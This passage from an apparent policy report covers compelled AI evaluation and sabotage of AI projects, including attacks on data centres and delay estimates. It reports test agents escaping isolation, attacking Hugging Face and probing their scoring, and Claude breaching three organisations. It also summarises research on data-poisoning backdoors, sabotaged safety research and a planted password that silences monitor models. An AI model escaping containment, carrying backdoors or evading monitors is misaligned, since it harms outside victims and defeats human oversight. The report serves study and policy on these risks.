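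The last step is a remedy, which in extreme cases could be a recall, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, the Commission can use a preliminary finding to keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings. European customers would lose the model needlessly if that finding proved wrong. Even if the finding was right, the order might leave much of the danger in place, because the company could go on using the model in its offices in California, and nobody can recall published weights from the computers of everyone who has downloaded them.

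### Accidents during tests in 2026

To find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers give it tools and a target. They often remove the filters that normally make it refuse, to measure how dangerous it can be. Safety then depends heavily on the test environment, which should contain imitation targets and have no connection to other people's computers, but this protection failed repeatedly in 2026.

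OpenAI was running such an evaluation in July when its agents left an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In an independent investigation, METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

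The test's monitoring failed, as did its isolation. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI ran the test, but it found out only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic's accidents had a simpler cause. Its testing partner Irregular misconfigured an evaluation, which gave the company's model Claude real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation. KultureGeek reports that Claude then entered the systems of three organisations without permission. The incidents went back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until July 30, according to the Anadolu Agency article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and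 an unnamed internal model. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, while in Anthropic's tests the barrier was missing. A more capable model might get past a barrier that contained its predecessor, so testers have to strengthen isolation as models improve. A missing barrier is an ordinary human mistake that an independent check before the test could catch. Models from Meta and Google also caused breaches in misconfigured tests. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes Virkkunen as saying that other companies had also had incidents.

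Accidents can also happen when governments do the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 runs. If each action happened in a separate run, 16% of runs were affected, but because the sample is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 23%. An unsanctioned action is also not necessarily a break-in, so this figure is not directly comparable to the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

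These numbers don't measure the risk of a compelled evaluation, because developers ran the tests themselves, hired a partner, or cooperated with a public institute. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests passed without trouble, and even the Commission has had to ask how many incidents there were. Compulsion could make accidents more likely if a developer withheld practical help or a tight deadline left no time to check the equipment, but less likely if the regulator insisted on precautions that a hurried company would skip.

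The accidents are better evidence about which precautions matter. Someone who did not build the test environment should confirm that it has no route to the internet. If a developer and a contractor share the work, they should agree in writing who makes that check. Someone should watch the agents during the test and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI was unaware of the problem for a week, which is also a strong reason to keep logs that the agents cannot reach. An EU order to switch off the developer's logging would be dangerous if the evaluators had no replacement ready.

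### American law and voluntary access

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 92. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can therefore find out what a company knew about an accident and what it told the public, but it has no special procedure for obtaining weights and testing a model. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

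States are filling part of the gap. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). As with Article 91, New York will depend largely on what companies notice and report. Illinois has an audit law, whose value depends on what the auditors may see and who chooses and pays them.

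Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check with secure access to non-public information, and they grade audits at four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more internal information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the paper considers the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. Legal compulsion does not remove this obstacle, because a regulator can obtain a set of weights by order and still be unable to prove that the company is running the same model elsewhere.

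The paper also recommends safeguards against auditors favouring the companies they audit, including standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Without similar supervision, a state that requires audits may get favourable reports from the least demanding firms.

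The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Breaking these promises would not in itself be illegal, but a company that falsely told customers it was keeping them might get into legal trouble, since the FTC can treat a false claim as deception.

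Embedded evaluators could observe a developer more closely than a single audit allows. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines them as qualified independent outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They can see internal models that no customer uses, and they may notice when a company changes its practices between formal assessments. If embedded evaluators had been watching OpenAI's evaluation in July, they might have connected it with Hugging Face sooner, although their presence would not have fixed the isolation.

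Their weakness is that the developer usually sets the terms, as OpenAI did for its restrictive pilot. EU rules could compel employee-level access for an evaluation, but not yet for a permanent observer. The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, where topics include how to resolve disputes over scope, what evaluators may publish and how long a company may delay publication. If an evaluator with full access needs the company's permission to report what it finds, it protects the public only if the company acts on the findings.

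### The case for and against outside testing

The accidents strengthen the argument that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety. The companies did not fully understand their own systems, and commercial pressure discourages them from looking too hard for further gaps. Virkkunen argues that competition is now so fierce that firms may release products without enough testing. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results for itself. Deeper access also makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

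The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, agrees that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", and in practice the companies decide when that is. Voluntary testing works best with developers that already want to be tested, so a regulator needs the power to compel the others.

Opponents of compelled testing can point to the same accidents. Each additional test of offensive skills gives a dangerous system another chance to escape, and each additional tester might leak information. Good evaluators are scarce, and Virkkunen herself says that models are becoming harder to assess and that the work takes a lot of talent and time. An inexperienced team in a hurry could cause harm during a test and then certify an unsafe model as safe. Compelled testing can also strain diplomatic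 relations. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension.

These objections are stronger against testing than against requests for documents or interviews. A test in which a model attacks computers can cause the harm that the regulator wants to prevent, while an agent cannot escape because an official reads an incident report or interviews an engineer. The Commission's approach of asking questions first, and evaluating only if the answers fall short, is therefore sensible on safety grounds as well as legal ones. But it should not be a reason to avoid evaluation altogether. The developers were already running these dangerous tests before anyone compelled them to, and some of the victims were outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

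## How outsiders can disrupt training and testing

A state that fears a rival's AI project but cannot obtain documents or inspections may try to stop the work instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, describes the state's options as a ladder on which each step is more violent and harder to deny than the one below. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rival powers to make the steps clear to each other so that nobody misreads a limited attack and escalates needlessly.

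### The ladder of disruption

The lowest step is espionage, which stops nothing by itself but helps a state identify what it could attack. The next is covert degradation, in which insiders or hackers secretly interfere with a training run so that it slows down or produces a disappointing model. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disables a data centre or its power supply in a way the owner is unlikely to mistake for a fault. The fourth is physical attack, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary. The highest step is wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

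The ladder omits two measures that a state can take without interfering with a data centre. The state can seize chips on their way to a buyer, or stop its companies from selling chips and chipmaking machines. The paper discusses chip controls separately, mainly as a way to keep AI from terrorists and small hostile states, but the United States also restricts these sales to China, its main rival in AI.

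| Class | Purpose | Visibility | Can the victim recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what a project is doing | Usually hidden | Work continues, but nobody can take the secret back |
| Covert degradation | Slow a run or spoil its result | Hidden at first, and easily mistaken for a fault | Yes, if a clean checkpoint survives |
| Overt cyberattack | Halt work at a site | Obvious, though the attacker may deny it | Usually, from backups and with repairs |
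| Physical attack | Destroy or disable a site | Obvious | Only by repairing or rebuilding, which can take many months |
| Wider hostilities | Force a government to give up a project | Obvious | Often not, because people may die |
| Interception of chips (not on the ladder) | Keep a particular shipment from a buyer | Obvious to the buyer | Yes, if the buyer can find other chips |
| Denial of supplies (not on the ladder) | Limit what a rival can build in future | Usually public | Yes, if the supplier relents or the buyer finds another source |

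Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same step as covert degradation, although theft does not slow the victim down. Theft alone therefore does nothing for a government that wants fewer dangerous systems, but it may greatly help one that wants to catch up.

Covert degradation is hard to recognise because large training runs often fail anyway. Meta reported in 2024 that training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or almost eight times a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Most of Meta's interruptions came from faulty hardware. A few more caused by sabotage would not look suspicious, and engineers who did suspect it would have to rule out thousands of ordinary faults. If sabotage made a model perform poorly, they might also blame their own method and abandon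 a good idea, which could set them back further than the lost time.

Outsiders who shut down an evaluation usually delay the developer only briefly, because the model's weights survive and the developer can repeat the test. Falsifying the results could do more harm, since a developer that trusted them might release a dangerous model.

### Chips that never arrive

Intercepting a shipment works best before a run begins. If a developer expected 100,000 chips and someone seized a quarter of them, a run planned for 145 days would take 193 on the rest. The developer could instead wait for replacements, which would be sensible if they would arrive within about seven weeks.

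Denying supplies works more slowly and has no immediate effect on chips that a rival has already installed. It can still hold a country back for years, as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's memory shortage suggests. The supplier loses sales, and the buyer gains a reason to build its own industry, which will remain even if the supplier later resumes sales.

Denying a company chips also makes physical attacks on it more effective. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A company that can order new chips after an attack loses the time it takes to deliver and install them, while one under sanctions may have to smuggle them in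 or do without.

### How much time disruption buys

The 145-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier gives a rough idea of the delays. Suppose an intruder starts corrupting the weights and the developer notices after 20 days. Engineers need another five days to find the cause. If they have a clean checkpoint from just before the attack, they can load it and repeat the 20 days of work, and the run finishes 25 days late.

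Losing chips has a different effect because the work already done survives. If a run has *R* days left and loses a fraction *f* of its chips, the delay is *R* × *f* / (1 − *f*). At the halfway point, 72.5 days remain, so losing a quarter of the chips delays the run by 72.5 × 0.25 / 0.75, or about 24 days.

| What happens in the 145-day run | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption found after 20 days, clean checkpoint from just before it | 20 + 5 | 25 days |
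| The same, but the latest clean checkpoint is 10 days older | 10 + 20 + 5 | 35 days |
| Corruption starts on day 60 and is found on day 80, no clean checkpoint | 80 + 5 | 85 days |
| Hidden faults slow the whole run by 10% | 145 / 0.9 − 145 | 16 days |
| A quarter of the chips lost halfway | 72.5 / 0.75 − 72.5 | 24 days |
| All chips lost halfway, spare site with half as many | 72.5 / 0.5 − 72.5 | 73 days |
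| All chips lost halfway, no spare site | Time to rebuild or find other chips | Months, perhaps years |

These figures assume that speed falls in proportion to the number of chips and that the run restarts immediately. The true delays would often be longer, because engineers would have to reconfigure the cluster, and a site that has lost a quarter of its chips to a bomb may also have lost power.

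A less violent attack can cause a longer delay. In the example, corruption that destroys every usable checkpoint delays the run by 85 days, while bombing a quarter of the chips delays it by 24. Losing the same chips would cause a 48-day delay at the start of the run, but only a five-day delay on day 130. An attacker would therefore want to know how far a run has progressed, but satellites and electricity meters cannot reliably show this.

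A delay to one run can also set the whole project back by less than the length of that delay. While the chips are idle or repeating old work, researchers can improve their algorithms, prepare data and refine an earlier model. The next run may use a better method than the interrupted one and recover some of the lost time.

### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert degradation to Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

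Nobody has established how long this delayed Iran's nuclear programme. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence for a serious setback was weak, because Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly slowing it. She also argued that the attack had made Iran more careful about protecting its plants.

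The dispute depends on how fast Iran would have expanded its capacity if nobody had attacked it. Capacity grew despite Stuxnet, but it might have grown faster without the attack. The thousand broken centrifuges don't settle the question either, because Iran's machines were unreliable and it had spares. A state that sabotaged an AI project would be just as unsure of the effects, and would find it hard to decide whether to attack again.

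A covert attack on AI may be easier to recover from than Stuxnet was, because Iran had to replace broken machines, whereas a developer with a clean checkpoint can restore corrupted weights without buying anything. But if two AI developers are only a few months apart, a delay of 25 days might matter more to them than it would have to Iran's nuclear programme, which took decades.

### Drone strikes on data centres

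In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes by attacking Gulf states that host American forces, not trying to stop a training run. Its Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but nobody has publicly established that the strikes interrupted any of it.

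They certainly interrupted civilian life, as banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. The business news service EnterpriseAM reported that the bank ADCB's app and contact centre were still down after other companies had recovered by moving to AWS sites in Europe, Asia and the United States. EnterpriseAM lost its own website and had to restore missing data by hand from its office computers.

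AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). Separating the zones protects customers from a fire or a local power cut, but an attacker with long-range drones can reach all of them. In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. On September 15 AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

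The repairs give some idea of how long a physical attack can put a site out of action. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that, at the end of April, Amazon expected restoration to take several months. In September, Amazon still had no completion date and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. An outage of more than six months is longer than the whole training run in the example. But repeated attacks and continuing danger slowed this recovery, so a single strike in an otherwise peaceful country might cause a shorter outage.

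The strikes on Yandex came closer to AI training. The site in Sasovo, which Ukraine hit on the night of October 7, reportedly houses two of the company's three AI supercomputers (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). It shut down completely, as did a site in Vladimir a few days later, and Russians had trouble with email, payments and navigation. But Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on its own data centres and trying to disrupt military planning and communications. Russia is also years behind the leading AI countries, so the strikes hardly affected the global race.

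Outsiders still do not know how badly the strikes hurt Russian AI. The headline of the Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* describes them as derailing AI research. In Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, cybersecurity researcher Oleg Shakirov says nobody really knows the extent of the damage, though he assumes it is considerable because two sites were still down.

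Antena 3 also quotes Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, who says a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it would bring a concrete military advantage. A site that stores military secrets or runs military AI might qualify. It would be much harder to argue that a company's data centre meets these conditions if it is training a model with no military users, even if a foreign government sincerely feared what the model might later do.

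### What an attack leaves intact

On September 23, 2026, a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. This spare capacity abroad protected MiroHost's customers better than nearby zones protected AWS's customers in Bahrain.

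A frontier developer can copy this arrangement only in part. Storing checkpoints in another country costs little compared with the run that produced them, but keeping another 100,000 chips idle in case of an attack would be extremely expensive. A large developer could instead divert chips it normally uses to answer customers' questions, though this would slow its service and reduce its revenue. Smaller companies would have to rent chips, and might not find as many available as they need.

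Engineers also remember which settings failed, what data helped and how the unfinished model performed, so they can repeat the work faster than the first time. Deleting their code would inconvenience them, but they would probably have copies.

No attack on a company, even one that destroys its data centre, can stop others from using a method that the company has published or a spy has stolen. The attacker may be one of them, having learned the method while spying on the company. Published weights are just as hard to suppress. Disruption delays a project most when the project depends on a few large sites and on knowledge that nobody else has.

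### What defence costs

The cheapest protection is to keep clean copies where an intruder cannot alter them and to check them often. In the example, a developer that noticed the corruption after five days would lose ten days instead of 25. These checks do not prevent theft. Preventing theft requires tighter control over computers and staff, which takes time as well as money. Anthropic decided to postpone the initial training of its next model by about two months, partly to protect the weights. That is a longer delay than an attack discovered after 20 days would cause. The decision may still be wise, because a developer can repeat lost training but cannot recover stolen weights.

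Data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep intruders out, but few have any defence against aircraft. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators could build screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Such measures are worthwhile because, as Mint's *Decoded* points out, damage to power or cooling can close a site even when its servers are intact. Operators can also install sensors to detect drones, but aviation law generally forbids jamming them or shooting them down without official permission.

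The United Arab Emirates is considering much more extensive protection for its AI data centres. It had planned a single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 GW of capacity, whose first phase alone would cost $30 billion. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that purported to show the site and named it as a potential target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to build a network of sites across the country. They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and storage inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters, which spoke to the sources, could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

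Hendrycks and colleagues think that putting the largest projects underground would be ruinous. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. If that multiple applied to the 18 to 30 months that most data centres now need from concept to operation, an underground one would take 4.5 to 12.5 years. Its designers would have to plan cooling for chips that did not yet exist, and enlarging it later would be extremely difficult. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and an enemy could attack it during construction.

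These estimates are rough, and the authors want defence to be impractical, since their theory depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres. Their argument concerns a superpower with hypersonic missiles, and they say no above-ground data centre can currently be defended against those. The UAE also has to worry about drones, and nets, concrete and interceptors could stop some of them. Hardening is therefore more promising against a weak or distant enemy than against the rivals MAIM is about.

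Spreading a run over several sites protects it without fortifying any buildings. If the 100,000 chips were at 20 sites, losing one site halfway through would delay the run by only about four days. The disadvantage is slower training, and according to Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, a dispersed cluster would also take longer to build and cost more. If distance slowed the run by 10%, the developer would lose 16 days whether or not anybody attacked. If the destruction of a single large site would cause a year's delay, dispersal would save time on average as long as the chance of such an attack during the run were above about 4%, leaving aside the extra expense.

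A data centre's location also affects the safety of people nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. The first Emirati site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks whether states should also have to keep civilian data centres physically separate from military ones. Separation would give an attacker less excuse to hit a bank's servers, but it would be expensive for armed forces that now share commercial clouds with civilian customers.

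## How interference can make an AI system more dangerous

A developer can recover from an attack, finish its training run and release a model that is less safe than the one it would otherwise have built. The attack may have changed what the model learned, compromised the tests that should have caught a problem, or disabled the software that monitors the model in use. Interference can also give less careful developers or users access to stolen weights, or frighten a developer into rushing and hiding its work. Researchers have shown in experiments that outsiders can change what a model learns. The evidence for the other dangers is weaker, and some of it is only argument.

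### Degrading a model and subverting it

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two aims someone might have in tampering with a model's training. Model sabotage, in the paper's narrow sense, degrades the model, making it less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion gives it hidden behaviour that helps the attacker. For example, a sabotaged programming model writes poor code for everyone, while a subverted one might write good code for most customers and leave security holes in the software of a few.

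Developers are more likely to notice degradation than subversion, because they measure a model's performance throughout training. Engineers can mistake a slight slowdown for a hardware fault, but random damage to the weights causes a sudden rise in errors that they can see when they compare checkpoints. A subverted model may perform normally on the same measurements.

Some kinds of subversion are also harder to find than others. Testers can detect a political bias by asking a model about politics many times. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, called a trigger, which testers usually don't know. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative while trying to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough to do this, but that models may be soon.

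A state that only wants to slow a rival down has a reason to degrade the rival's model, and a degraded model is usually less dangerous because it can do less. The model could become more dangerous, though, if the attack weakened its training to refuse harmful requests more than it weakened its skills, because it would remain capable but refuse fewer of those requests. This is plausible, but the main poisoning experiments studied planted behaviour and did not test it.

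### What the poisoning experiments found

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported what were then the largest pretraining poisoning experiments. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

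With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish when the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents worked on them while making up only 0.00016% of the text. This contradicts the assumption in earlier research that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

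Gibberish is a nuisance, far less serious than a dangerous accident. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment it weakened with further training on clean data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

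In a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived the post-training, and when the trigger appeared, the agents could run a harmful command that the attacker had chosen.

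The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once on 92.7% of the requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so the developer would not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger and a large dose of poison, about half a million documents. With the other kind of trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. When the researchers cut the dose to 2,500 documents, it fell to 1.4%, based on a single run. Harmful actions therefore seem much harder to plant reliably than gibberish.

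Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the effect grew with model size. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they tested was tiny compared with a frontier model. Their backdoor also produced a single fixed command, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant equally durable behaviour that adapts to circumstances.

An outsider also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces planted content from web pages through data collection and filtering to a trained model, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such content can get through. This has apparently happened outside the laboratory too. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published text that DeepSeek used in training R1, and the text later let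 users bypass the model's safeguards. But an outsider cannot control which documents a developer keeps or exactly what a model learns from them. An employee with access to post-training data would have a better chance of success.

A successful backdoor causes an accident only if the developer's audits miss it and someone trusts the model with important work. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, January 2026), a rough research note, estimates that testers could probably catch a secret loyalty today just by examining how a model behaves. It adds that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. The note predates the acceleration in AI-built AI that Amodei described later that year, so its reassurance may not last long.

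It is also unclear whether states would attack models to degrade them. Banerjee and Aarne consider such attacks unlikely at present, because AI is not yet essential to weapons development and the United States and China are not in an urgent race. They expect this to change as armed forces come to depend on AI. A state that was caught would also face diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

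### Tests that pass an unsafe model

Corrupted tests can lead to an accident only if no independent test reveals the problem. AI companies are making this more plausible by giving their models a role in testing. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and assess whether new models behave as intended. It acknowledges that a model working against the company could make the next model less safe by inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments. Anthropic is mainly concerned about goals that Claude might develop by itself, but an outsider who subverted Claude could cause the same damage.

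There is some experimental evidence that such damage is hard to spot. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a human expert playing a hostile AI sabotaged safety research, and auditors had difficulty catching it. But the expert could interfere at every stage, from designing an experiment to presenting its results. Few foreign hackers would have that much access, so the study is better evidence about disloyal insiders and hostile models.

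A state that fears a rival's model also has little reason to help it pass a safety test. It would rather the model fail, since a false failure might delay release by weeks. An unsafe model is more likely to pass as a side effect of interference than by design. For example, an intruder might corrupt half the results of a safety test, and the developer might discover this a week before a planned release. A cautious company would repeat the test and release the model late, but a company under pressure might rely on the remaining results.

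Outside evaluators make this less likely if they run their own tests on their own equipment, because an attacker would then have to deceive them as well. Evaluators who only review the company's results give much less protection, since somebody may have altered those results.

### Agents without a monitor

Developers use software, including other AI models, to watch their agents and block dangerous actions. An attack that disabled this monitoring could cause an accident if the agents kept working and did something harmful while nobody was watching. It is realistic that agents would do harm unwatched, since OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. But OpenAI's monitoring failed without sabotage, and there is no publicly known case in which an outsider disabled a developer's monitoring and the developer's agents then caused harm.

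Forethought describes how subversion might make an AI system more dangerous. An attacker could plant a password that removes a model's safeguards, then use it on the copies of the model that serve as monitors, so that they no longer report what the other copies are doing. Nobody has demonstrated this in a working AI company, but the possibility is worth taking seriously. Anthropic already uses Claude to monitor agents on its own systems, and a monitor built from the same model as the agents may have the same hidden flaw. A company could use a competitor's model as the monitor instead, but it would have to show that model some of its most confidential work.

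A crude attack is less worrying in this respect than a subtle one. If a bomb cuts the power to a data centre, the agents stop along with their monitors. A developer can also program agents to halt whenever the monitor stops responding, although this means losing some work after a harmless fault. The danger is greatest when an attack disables only part of a system and the developer has not taken this precaution.

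### Stolen weights in less careful hands

Spying on a rival's project can end in the theft of its weights, giving a second organisation a dangerous model. The thief does not get the safeguards that the original developer runs alongside the model, such as filters on questions and answers or checks on who is using it. The thief can also change the model itself. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues retrained an existing model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. A thief would not need a trigger and could train the model to stop refusing altogether.

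States could probably carry out such a theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which a company at level five could withstand a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to four or five. The thief would still need people who understood the model and enough chips to run it.

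MAIM makes the problem worse because it depends on projects staying vulnerable to sabotage by rival states. Barnett and Scher point out that the same projects would have to keep their weights from terrorists and criminals. It is unclear whether anyone can do both, since a criminal group may be able to exploit the same weakness as a foreign intelligence agency. Barnett and Scher nevertheless rate the risk of misuse as low in a world governed by threats of sabotage. That rating is more plausible if the threats keep models so weak that stealing one does little harm.

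A state that has stolen a model has good reason to guard it, and some developers publish the weights of capable models anyway. Theft therefore adds danger only to the extent that the stolen model can do things that published models cannot. That difference may be large for the most capable unreleased models. It shrinks as published models catch up, but by then the state may have trained a better model from the stolen one.

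### Haste, secrecy and less safety research

Fear of sabotage can change a developer's behaviour even if nobody attacks. A company that expects to lose its data centre next year may try to finish its model this year. It may also stop publishing anything that would help an attacker, including safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this kind of hurry reduces safety research at each stage of AI progress. Suppose a developer that normally takes 12 months to reach the next level of capability starts doing it in six. Its safety researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models. If the company also moves half of those researchers to other work, the rest do a quarter as much research before the next generation arrives. A company that feels unable to stop also has less use for evaluations, because learning that a model is dangerous helps only if the company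 can hold the model back.

Supporters of fast development reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help but point out that faster development leaves researchers less time with each one. This is true, although a better assistant might do more in six months than a weaker one did in 12.

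They also argue that a race encourages secrecy, and good security can encourage it too. Forethought suggests that companies may need to restrict who knows the details of their audits, since an attacker who knew them could keep adjusting a poisoned model until it passed. This would be sensible, but it would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes in the audits. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing what an audit found while keeping the test questions secret.

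These points are all arguments rather than measured findings, and most of them concern competition, not sabotage. Nobody has measured how fear of an attack affects safety work. That fear can also make a developer slow down, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. A frightened developer is most likely to rush when it believes that finishing early will put it out of danger. It gains less by rushing if it expects a finished model to be attacked just as readily.

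### Could a halt prevent a worse accident?

Supporters of MAIM can reply that all these dangers are small compared with letting a reckless project succeed. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a developer might lose control of its system soon after AI began doing research by itself at machine speed. If so, a government that waited for clear proof of danger might wait too long. On this view, a subverted model or a skipped test would be worth accepting to stop such a project in time.

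This argument is serious because interference could be dangerous and still be safer than the alternative. Barnett and Scher, who oppose relying on sabotage, rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium when states threaten each other's projects and high when private companies develop AI with little regulation. They rate the risk of war as high when states rely on such threats. These ratings are their own judgements. They also warn that countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to build dangerous AI for economic reasons.

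The argument assumes that an attack would stop the dangerous system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a missile strike could halt work at a data centre almost immediately, but the developer may have another one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on advanced AI, backed by air strikes on data centres that violate it. The proposal depends on states being able to see dangerous progress and on a successful strike preventing it. Under a moratorium, other developers would also have agreed to stop, whereas they can carry on if one state attacks a single project on its own.

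### Three outcomes of the same attack

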